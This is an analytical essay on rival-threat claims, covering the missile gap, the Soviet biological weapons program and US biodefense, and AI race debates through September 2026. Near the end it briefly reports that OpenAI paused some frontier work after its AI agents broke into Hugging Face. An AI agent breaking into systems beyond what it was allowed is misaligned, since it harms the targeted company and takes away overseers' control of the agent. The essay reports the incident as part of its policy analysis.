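The change of measure was sensible, but the new forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high. To predict what the Soviets probably would do, analysts had to guess what they wanted. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which reproduces the conclusions of the February 1960 estimate, shows that analysts based the forecast partly on how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bases. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to strike first if war seemed imminent.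 But in a panel published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said Soviet records show that the leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States. On the same panel, Kaplan said that CIA analysts found low numbers hard to accept because a country with so few missiles could not be planning a first strike, so they would have had to rethink Soviet aims as well.

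British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from very similar, perhaps identical, raw material, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the American error. The difference came largely from the assumptions that analysts on each side brought to the evidence. British estimates of shorter-range Soviet missiles were relatively poor for most of the period, so the British method was not better in general.

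#### Missing evidence

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the true number was much higher. An interagency committee investigated and found no evidence for his claim. Lanphier then pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so the Soviets could not have carried out only six and be about to deploy a hundred, as forecast. The error turned out to be in the forecast.

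Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, estimated that deploying 500 missiles on schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody found traces of an effort on that scale either. But according to the CIA review, the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment.

They were right that an incomplete search proves little, but it does prove something. Suppose spy planes had covered a fifth of the places where a base might be, and that bases were equally likely to be anywhere. If there was one base, the chance of finding nothing would be 80%. If there were ten, it would be about 11%. The likelihood ratio, which compares the two chances, is about 7, so an empty search should have shifted opinion noticeably towards the lower number. (The fifth is an invented figure.)

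This reasoning fails if the rival hides its bases or puts them where nobody has looked. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, argued that the Soviet Union was hiding its missiles, and gave briefings on missiles concealed in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Concealment was possible, but someone who explains every empty photograph by concealment can never learn from a search that the missiles aren't there. Even the satellites could settle the question only by photographing nearly every place a missile could be.

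#### Who gained from high numbers

The Air Force was competing with the Army and Navy for money, and a large Soviet missile force was a reason to buy more American bombers and missiles. Its estimates of the Soviet force were usually the highest, and those of the Army and Navy, which wanted the money for other things, were the lowest. In August 1960, the Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 700 launchers in mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200.

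Self-interest explains only part of the error, although the pattern suggests bias. The true number in 1963 was 91, so even the lowest forecast was more than double that. The CIA, which had no stake in missile spending, forecast 400. In December 1957, when the forecasts were most extreme, the services disagreed about the range of the Soviet missile and the start of its tests but not about the numbers. Budget rivalry affected who overestimated most, but they all shared assumptions that contributed to the overestimates.

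People also could not tell which estimate was right from knowing who stood to gain from it. Kaplan writes that people in the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the Army and Navy's low figures partly because those services stood to gain from them. The head of naval intelligence had also damaged his credibility by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy's estimates were the closest, and in June 1961 they correctly put the number of launchers at no more than a few.

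Relying on one source with a stake in the answer can also make a careful analysis misleading. Strategists at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, got most of their intelligence from the Air Force. They tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets had fewer missiles than expected, using figures of 250 and 150. They thought these figures were low because they didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

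#### Boasts and comparisons

Khrushchev encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He later boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. According to Naftali, he bluffed because he knew the Soviet Union was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. The bluff helped his American opponents argue for forces that would leave the Soviet Union further behind.

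Intelligence analysts estimated Soviet forces and left American forces to the Defense Department. Politicians, journalists and officials arrived at the gap by comparing the number of missiles the Soviets might build with the smaller number the United States planned to build. In 1959, for example, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. This kind of comparison makes almost any rival look ahead, because it measures the most the rival could do against what the other side intends to do.

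### What Kennedy was told

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. That year 47% of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in producing missiles and rockets, according to an opinion piece on the History News Network. Some writers accuse Kennedy of knowing the gap was false. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that CIA briefers told Kennedy so during the campaign, and that he lied about it as president.

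Dulles briefed Kennedy for over two hours on 23 July 1960 and covered Soviet missiles, according to his letter to Eisenhower, quoted in Day's *Of myths and missiles*. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Nothing in the letter indicates that Dulles told Kennedy there was no gap. It would have been odd if he had, because nine days later the intelligence agencies issued an estimate in which Dulles favored a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. A CIA history of these briefings, the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, states that the missile gap issue in the 1960 debates came directly from US intelligence analyses.

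Kennedy deserves criticism for how he used the estimates. By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely and had been pushing back their projected dates, and Kaplan writes that Democrats had heard both Gates and Eisenhower say there would be no gap. Yet that October Kennedy said on television, without qualification, that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. On another occasion he was more open about the uncertainty, saying that if the country had to err, "I want us to err on the side of security."

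The charge that Kennedy lied is also weak for his first weeks in office. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favored the United States. Kennedy then said publicly that it was too early to judge. He had reason to doubt the gap, because Eisenhower had told him the day before the inauguration that it did not exist. But on 14 February Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note describing the evidence on Soviet deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". Kennedy's answer was politically convenient, but it also matched what his intelligence officials thought.

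Eisenhower had resisted the panic better than most. When talk of a missile gap began to spread in 1958, he asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide reported that the forecasts had relied on a second bomber factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower could not easily explain his confidence to the public, because the U-2 flights were secret. The flights had never covered enough ground to prove how weak the Soviets were, so the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* goes too far in stating that U-2 photographs did so.

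### What the belief did to American policy

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen nuclear weapons programs at once. Within months of taking office, Kennedy obtained two defense budget increases that together exceeded 15%, according to the publisher's summary of Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004). Preble argues that the new administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify the build-up. Kennedy also increased spending because he faced a crisis over Berlin in 1961 and wanted stronger conventional forces.

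*The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) reports that by the crisis of October 1962, the United States had 203 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 36. Counting bombers and submarines, the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons. A country with such a lead can be tempted to use it. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Some of them apparently expected the American lead to be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. At the time of the meeting, the official estimate was still that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers.

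Some of the responses made sense even without a gap. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an influential 1959 article by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, argued that the United States should aim for forces that could survive an attack and strike back, not for matching Soviet missile numbers. Spreading bombers over more bases served that purpose whether the Soviets had 50 missiles or 500, and it did little to threaten them. Building hundreds of extra missiles was harder to justify if the forecast was wrong, and it gave the Soviets more to fear. However, Wohlstetter's urgency relied on the same inflated estimates.

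### Do governments always overestimate their rivals?

Thielmann describes several later American scares that also proved unfounded, but governments do not always exaggerate threats. Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that after the missile gap, through much of the 1960s, American officials forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets went on to build. The Soviet force grew greatly. A declassified estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, puts it at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972.

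Wohlstetter argued against the idea that exaggerated American fears drove an arms race in which each side reacted to the other. *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) reports Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" was as misleading as it was informative, though Gray thought the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) has revived Wohlstetter's argument against critics who say that American weapons programs are unnecessary and provoke an opponent into building more.

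Forecasts that were too low refute the claim that officials always exaggerate, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that each side reacts to the other. The Soviet build-up came after the American one and may have been partly a response to it. If so, forecasters who ignored that response would have guessed too low. The totals alone are not enough to establish whether this happened, because the Soviets had their own reasons for wanting more missiles. Forecasters who had just been embarrassed by an overestimate may also have overcorrected. In either case, simply lowering an estimate of a rival is not a reliable way to correct it.

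Analysts could count Soviet launchers once satellites could photograph the whole country, but no photograph shows whether an AI laboratory tests its models properly. The incentives to deceive also differ, because Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, while a developer accused of carelessness wants to look more careful than it is. The missile gap therefore gives no reason to think that a rival's safety practices are better than they appear, and in the case of the Soviet biological weapons program, the truth was worse than the official account.

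The missile gap bears more directly on claims about how fast a rival is moving and how far ahead it might get than on claims about its safety practices. The rival-safety argument depends on both kinds of claim. Kennedy wanted to err on the side of security, and he assumed that building more missiles was the safe choice. In AI, rushing can itself cause an accident, so a worst-case estimate of a rival's progress is cautious only if it is paired with an equally pessimistic estimate of what speeding up one's own work could do.

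## What do biological weapons and biodefence show about suspicion of a rival?

The missile gap was a false alarm, but American suspicions about Soviet biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to cause disease, were correct. The Soviet Union wrongly suspected the United States of the same thing. Both countries had signed a treaty banning the weapons, and neither had the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

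### The treaty and the secret program

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons program, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed an international ban. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to Congress by the arms control scholar Leitenberg (2014), the Soviet Union opposed the British draft until 1971. It then negotiated the final text with the United States, and together they removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

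At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organization that was civilian in name only. Alibek describes it in *Biohazard*, his memoir of working there, as the hub of more than forty sites. At least seven factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start.

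Historians still don't know what the Soviet weapons were for. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets could deliver them to any part of the United States except Alaska, so he infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, finds it hard to believe that such a huge program produced such limited weapons, and suspects that the rest is still secret.

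### What Western governments knew

For most of this time, Western governments had little good evidence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgment that intelligence from the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value" and that it improved only a little in the 1980s. Some reports are still secret, so analysts may have known more than the public record shows.

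The strongest public clue to the Soviet biological weapons program was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The Soviet government blamed infected livestock. But according to Time's *New report on germ research*, the symptoms looked like those of the much deadlier form that people catch by breathing in spores, and Western intelligence agencies already suspected that a military site in the city was developing biological weapons. The spores had in fact escaped from a weapons plant and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviet program was therefore careless as well as illegal, and the people it harmed were Soviet citizens. At the time, the United States could challenge the official explanation but had no right to inspect the site.

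British and American officials got much better evidence in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. (Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates it to March.) Pasechnik could tell the officials what the scientists were trying to make, which satellite photographs would not have shown.

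Defectors' accounts could be incomplete or wrong. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top, so they knew far more about the research than about its purpose. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports a talk in which Leitenberg advised against relying on press stories based on Alibek, because only some of what Alibek said was right. Leitenberg thought, for example, that Alibek's account of germ warheads on long-range missiles was untrue, and that the Soviets had worked on the idea but dropped it.

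### How the inspections collapsed

In March 1990 the United States and Britain privately asked the Soviet government to end the program. Over the next sixteen months, their leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. He was also losing control of the country, and his military officials habitually lied to him.

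Under pressure from the United States, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. He promised to close it and dismiss the officials in charge, but he did not dismiss them, and more defectors reported that the work was continuing. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to let the other two countries visit its Defense Ministry's biological facilities. The three governments still had to negotiate how the visits would work, and Russian negotiators stalled from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996. Twenty years later, Zilinskas reported that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and maintains that all the Soviet work was defensive.

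Foreigners did get into many of the other sites. American and European governments paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities to civilian work, which gave them enough access to confirm that the new work was legitimate. Offering money achieved more there than a signed promise did at the military laboratories, perhaps because the civilian institutes needed the money and the military could refuse.

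It is hard to know how much the inspections in Britain's original draft would have achieved. Wellerstein thinks inspectors could not have verified the purpose of research, but a stockpile of many tons of anthrax would have been difficult to hide. The Soviet Union partly avoided this problem by keeping factories ready to produce the agents instead of storing everything in advance, and its large civilian biotechnology industry provided a cover story. But inspectors would at least have had grounds to ask why the country needed so much spare capacity.

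### Why the United States did not match the Soviet program

Better evidence lowered the American estimate of Soviet strength in the case of the missile gap, but it confirmed suspicions of a Soviet biological weapons program and showed that the program was bigger than almost any outsider had known. Discounting accusations against rivals as a rule would have led to the wrong conclusion about biological weapons.

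Yet the United States did not restart its own program when it learned this. More American germ weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and it had given up biological weapons partly because it thought they had little military use. Resuming production would also have destroyed the treaty that made the Soviet program illegal, and with it the grounds for demanding that Moscow stop. Two premises of the argument for acceleration were true in this case, that the rival was going ahead regardless and that its conduct was worse. But going faster would not have reduced the danger, and the United States had other options, such as questioning defectors, pressing Soviet leaders and paying to convert laboratories.

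Those responses worked slowly and incompletely. The Soviet Union broke the Convention for more than fifteen years, which Carus calls possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War, and Leitenberg could not establish when the program ended or whether it had. The case shows that a country can hold back without much loss when matching its rival would gain it very little, but not that restraint persuades the rival to follow. That condition is harder to meet in AI, because a more capable system is useful to its owner whatever the rival does.

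### The Soviet suspicion of the United States

Soviet officials did not believe that Nixon had ended the American program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that the United States was converting to cancer research, and he complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

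The Soviets theorized that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to companies and universities. Soviet intelligence never found any such work, but as with the missing Soviet missile bases, the failed search did not end the suspicion. Wellerstein says the Soviets were convinced because they would have cheated in the same position, an error called mirror-imaging. They were in fact hiding their own weapons work inside a supposedly civilian organization.

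Mirror-imaging also distorted how Soviet officials read public documents. In 1970 a US Army staff college journal published an article that speculated about biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea. Zilinskas assumes that the article reached General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet program, and that Smirnov treated it as a sign of American plans.

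Some people had their own reasons to encourage the suspicion. By the late 1960s the program had produced so little that military leaders considered ending it, and Smirnov wanted to save it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, which the Soviet state had suppressed for decades in favor of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Colleagues remembered Ovchinnikov saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but he thinks Ovchinnikov won over Soviet leaders partly by arguing that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons.

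This is a plausible account of how a claim about a rival can serve people who care little whether it is true, but it is a reconstruction. The Soviet files on the decision remain closed, and most of the witnesses were scientists who were not present when it was made. Zilinskas gives other motives, including a general policy of copying American military technology and fear of a war with China, which had a much larger population.

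From 1949, the Soviet government also ran a campaign of charges it knew to be false, claiming that Americans were using biological weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War. Outsiders could not easily tell which accusations Soviet officials believed.

### American disinformation

The United States made the Soviet error worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons research. The operation continued after Nixon's announcement in November 1969, and a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year. But as Wellerstein points out, nobody in Moscow would have believed an American statement that the earlier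 intelligence was fabricated.

Historians disagree about how much harm the messages did. Garthoff (2000), a historian and former CIA analyst, raised the possibility in *Polyakov's Run* that American intelligence had been too clever. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints an account of a conference where Garthoff said a double-agent operation may have spurred the Soviets to produce deadlier chemical and biological agents. In that operation, an Army sergeant named Cassidy fed the Soviets false information for two decades, much of it about chemical weapons.

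Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he believed the disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He also had Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, none of which mention the American operation. The documents are weak evidence on this point, and Leitenberg acknowledges that they shed no light on it. They begin about fifteen years after the decision, and an official who had believed the messages would have recorded them as intelligence about an American program, not as disinformation.

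Two years earlier, Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas had seemed to give the disinformation more weight. The Bangor Daily News quotes the book as suggesting that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The two positions are compatible, since Soviet leaders could have decided to break the treaty for their own reasons and then made more of one weapon because they thought the Americans were making it too.

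The messages ended a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion, so they could have influenced it. But the Soviet leadership had already issued a secret decree in August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American program, which was real at that time. Smirnov and Ovchinnikov were also pushing for the expansion, and the Soviets were in the habit of copying American technology, so it would probably have gone ahead without the disinformation. The messages may still have made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue that the Americans had stopped.

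Nixon's decision was genuine, and journalists watched the United States destroy the weapons. The Soviets still could not rule out a hidden program, and the United States was telling them through a spy that one existed. A developer or government that wants its restraint to reassure a rival must let the rival check it, and must make sure that nobody on its own side is bluffing.

### Copying a rival's weapons for defense

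The Soviet program continued to influence American policy after the Cold War, through biodefense, which is research and preparation to protect people against biological attack. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, an article from 2004, describes three secret projects that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had begun by 2001:

- In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had developed, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.
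- In Project Clear Vision, a contractor for the CIA rebuilt and tested a small germ bomb of Soviet design.
- In Project Bacchus, a Defense Department agency set up a mock production plant to see whether someone could make an agent like anthrax in quantity with equipment already on the market.

The New York Times revealed the projects on 4 September 2001. The government said all three were legal because their purpose was defensive. The Convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." But a separate clause bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict." Several legal scholars argued that this clause has no exception for defense, and that rebuilding the Soviet bomb in Clear Vision therefore violated the Convention.

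The critics have the better argument about the clause's purpose. If a country could build germ bombs and call them defensive, it could assemble every part of a weapon, and nobody could tell whether it was complying. But the government's reading is not absurd, because someone who copies a bomb to study it does not intend to use it for hostile purposes. The Convention has no inspectors who could have examined the work and given an opinion.

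Tucker also thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the treaty if Iran had carried out the same projects in secret. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the Convention make to build confidence in one another, although it had long held up its own declarations as a model. Congress did not know that the agencies had gone beyond the limits set in 1975, and the National Security Council's staff did not fully know about some of the work. In the disinformation case, too, one part of the government had undermined a policy that the rest believed the government was following.

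The secrecy also affected the treaty itself. In August 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft agreement, negotiated over six years, that would have added mandatory declarations and inspections to the Convention. It did so partly because visits to American biodefense laboratories might expose secret research. The Soviet program, which had flourished without inspections, had partly inspired that research.

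#### The case for the research and the case against

Officials argued that they needed to study new threats in advance because medicines and vaccines take years to develop. If an enemy might have made a germ that defeats an existing vaccine, knowing before an attack is useful. Gerald Parker, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's program for analyzing such threats, said that its scientists would not make germs more dangerous just to see what would happen, but might do so if they had reliable information that somebody else already had.

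Tucker doubted that the benefits of the research were worth the risks. The terrorists he knew of were using crude methods, and scientists who try to guess what an enemy will invent tend to imagine what they would invent themselves. The research could also create the danger it was meant to prevent, if someone with access stole the results. He noted that whoever mailed anthrax to American targets in 2001 seemed to have experience in biodefense. In 2008 the FBI named an Army biodefense scientist, Bruce Ivins, as the person responsible. He had died before prosecutors could charge him.

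Tucker's main argument is that this kind of research creates a security dilemma. Defensive and offensive work on germs can look almost identical from outside and differ mainly in intent. Because intent is hard to judge, a cautious government reacts to what its rival can do, and may start similar research. Secrecy makes this worse, as did the tighter laboratory security that the United States introduced after 2001. The new security was meant to keep germs away from terrorists, but it also made it harder for foreigners to see what the laboratories were doing.

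In 2004 this was a prediction, and there is still little direct evidence for it. Some comes from Russia in 2012, when Putin wrote about future weapons based on "genetic" and other new technologies and his defense minister promised to develop weapons of that kind. Zilinskas reports that some Russian commentators supported the plan because they claimed the United States was already developing such weapons. Their comments show that people used the argument, but not that American research caused the Russian plan, since a government that wants a weapon for other reasons can still cite a rival to justify it.

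Of the three projects, Jefferson has the best defense, because the Russian strain existed, Russia refused to share it, and the question about the vaccine had a practical answer. Tucker himself would allow tests of vaccines and drugs against germs that another country has already engineered, if the president authorizes each study after several agencies review it. His objection is strongest against making new germs that no enemy is known to have, because doing so creates a real risk of theft or an accident in response to work that the rival is only guessed to be doing.

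He also proposed preparations that would alarm nobody. Researchers could develop treatments that work against many diseases, and the government could build the capacity to produce a new medicine within weeks or months of identifying a new germ. These would help against a natural epidemic as well as an attack, and they don't depend on guessing correctly what a rival is doing. To reassure other countries, he wanted the United States to declare all its projects, including the secret ones, while withholding technical details, and to conduct more of the research jointly with allies and eventually with Russia.

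### When doubts about foreign laboratories led to restriction

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, about "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning experiments that could make a germ or toxin more harmful or help it spread. In it, he criticized the previous administration for funding biological research in China and other countries where the United States had little oversight and could not reasonably expect anyone to enforce safety rules. This criticism is much closer to the claim at issue in AI than the Cold War accusations were, because it concerns carelessness rather than a secret weapons program.

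The order directed agencies to stop funding this research in "countries of concern," such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also directed them to suspend federally funded work of this kind in the United States, at least until the government had a new policy on it. Someone using the rival-safety argument might have concluded instead that American laboratories should do more of this research, and do it faster. But Trump complained of insufficient oversight at home as well as abroad, so he was not assuming that laboratories were safe because they were American.

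The order contains no measurements of safety in Chinese or American laboratories, so it is not evidence about which are more careful. Restricting a careless rival this way also works only as far as the rival depends on what is withheld. The United States can withdraw its own money, but a Chinese laboratory can carry on with Chinese money, and American officials may then know less about what it is doing.

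## How have AI companies and governments used claims about rivals' safety?

By September 2026, companies and officials had been arguing about AI rivals for more than ten years, but they had seldom offered evidence about how careful those rivals were. That month President Trump treated competition with China as a reason not to restrict AI, although in May 2025 he had treated weak oversight in Chinese laboratories as a reason to restrict biological research.

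### Founding statements

Google was the first rival in these arguments. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people were almost certainly going to build AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman only hinted that Google would handle the technology worse. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

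In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise follows from the argument that a company should race careless rivals, since that argument implies that it should make way for a careful one. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were careful, and it has an interest in deciding that none are. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, and Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Altman publicly replied to Anthropic that month that the frontier needed pacing, but he did not offer to stop competing.

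Amodei recalled in November 2026 that Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could make the whole industry safer by publishing its techniques and by hiring people whom other companies wanted. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, rivals are careless partly because of their incentives, and a company can make them less careless without getting ahead of them. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. His evidence is mostly his own view of Anthropic's record.

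By 2024 the rival in these arguments was usually China. *不能让中国追上* ("China must not be allowed to catch up"), published by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarizes a Guardian report on how this happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 165-page work for a government project to reach superintelligence before China, because superintelligence would bring decisive economic and military power. Months later a commission that advises Congress on China adopted much the same reasoning. Because this argument was about power, it would have applied equally if China's safety practices had been excellent.

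Amodei did offer evidence about safety in early 2025, when he discussed DeepSeek with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He said that in Anthropic's tests DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing dangerous information about biological weapons. This evidence came from a competitor and covered only one model from one company.

### The American dispute of September 2026

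The dispute began inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

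Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. All three men were judging their own side, which is rare in this debate and gives their criticism more weight than a competitor's.

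Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered on the same day as Coxon's post. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. Bessent predicted what China would do but did not say whether Chinese developers were careful.

Amodei's essay of 12 September called for slower frontier AI development but accepted Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing." He added that even if those projects avoided the risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. He concluded that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

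The passage contains no evidence about how Chinese developers test or monitor their models. The description of American companies is also hard to reconcile with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that Amodei discusses in the same essay. Six days earlier, Pachocki had written that no laboratory was careful enough to continue at full speed for long.

Amodei would fear even a careful China, so the first half of his argument is almost unnecessary, and his objection is mainly to Chinese power. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports, with some scorn, that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China."

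Amodei's rule about the lead also limits how much a slowdown could improve safety. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could spend eight months on safety once, and would then have to keep pace with China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years are necessary and that the American lead is far shorter. He would first pause research, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Both want to stay ahead of China if it will not cooperate, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs, and so about whether a deal with China is a later step or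 the step the whole plan depends on.

Altman and Musk supported Amodei within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Neither man mentioned China or accused anyone of carelessness in his reply.

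President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal the next day, during a trip to Ireland. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes his reason: "We're leading China in AI." He wanted to keep it that way. But if the United States is ahead, it has some room to slow down, and Amodei's proposal relies on that lead. Trump also denied that there was much to fear, calling the warnings "a hoax" and insisting that robots would not take over the world. Someone who believes that has no use for the rival-safety argument, because a careless rival would not be a great danger either.

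His administration had previously restrained AI development, even though China was competing just as hard then. In June 2026, it banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban was short and covered one company, so it held back AI development less than a general slowdown would have, but it shows that officials were weighing safety against speed case by case.

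Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium on 15 September and left regulation to the companies. But according to the Reuters report that Qi cites, Bessent thought that week that the laboratories should be accountable for what they created, so long as the United States stayed ahead. Holding companies responsible for harm is a different policy from letting them regulate themselves, and a claim about China does not show which is better.

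### The Chinese replies

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI. Global Times then published a series of articles in which Chinese analysts attacked the Americans' motives. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said the United States assumes other countries will do to it what it would do to them. Historians have attributed the same kind of thinking, known as mirror-imaging, to Soviet officials in the case of biological weapons.

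Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) gave the most detailed reply. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It also listed Anthropic's recent commitments for computing power, including $45 billion to one supplier, $35 billion to another and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. OpenAI, which had endorsed the slowdown, had just released a new model.

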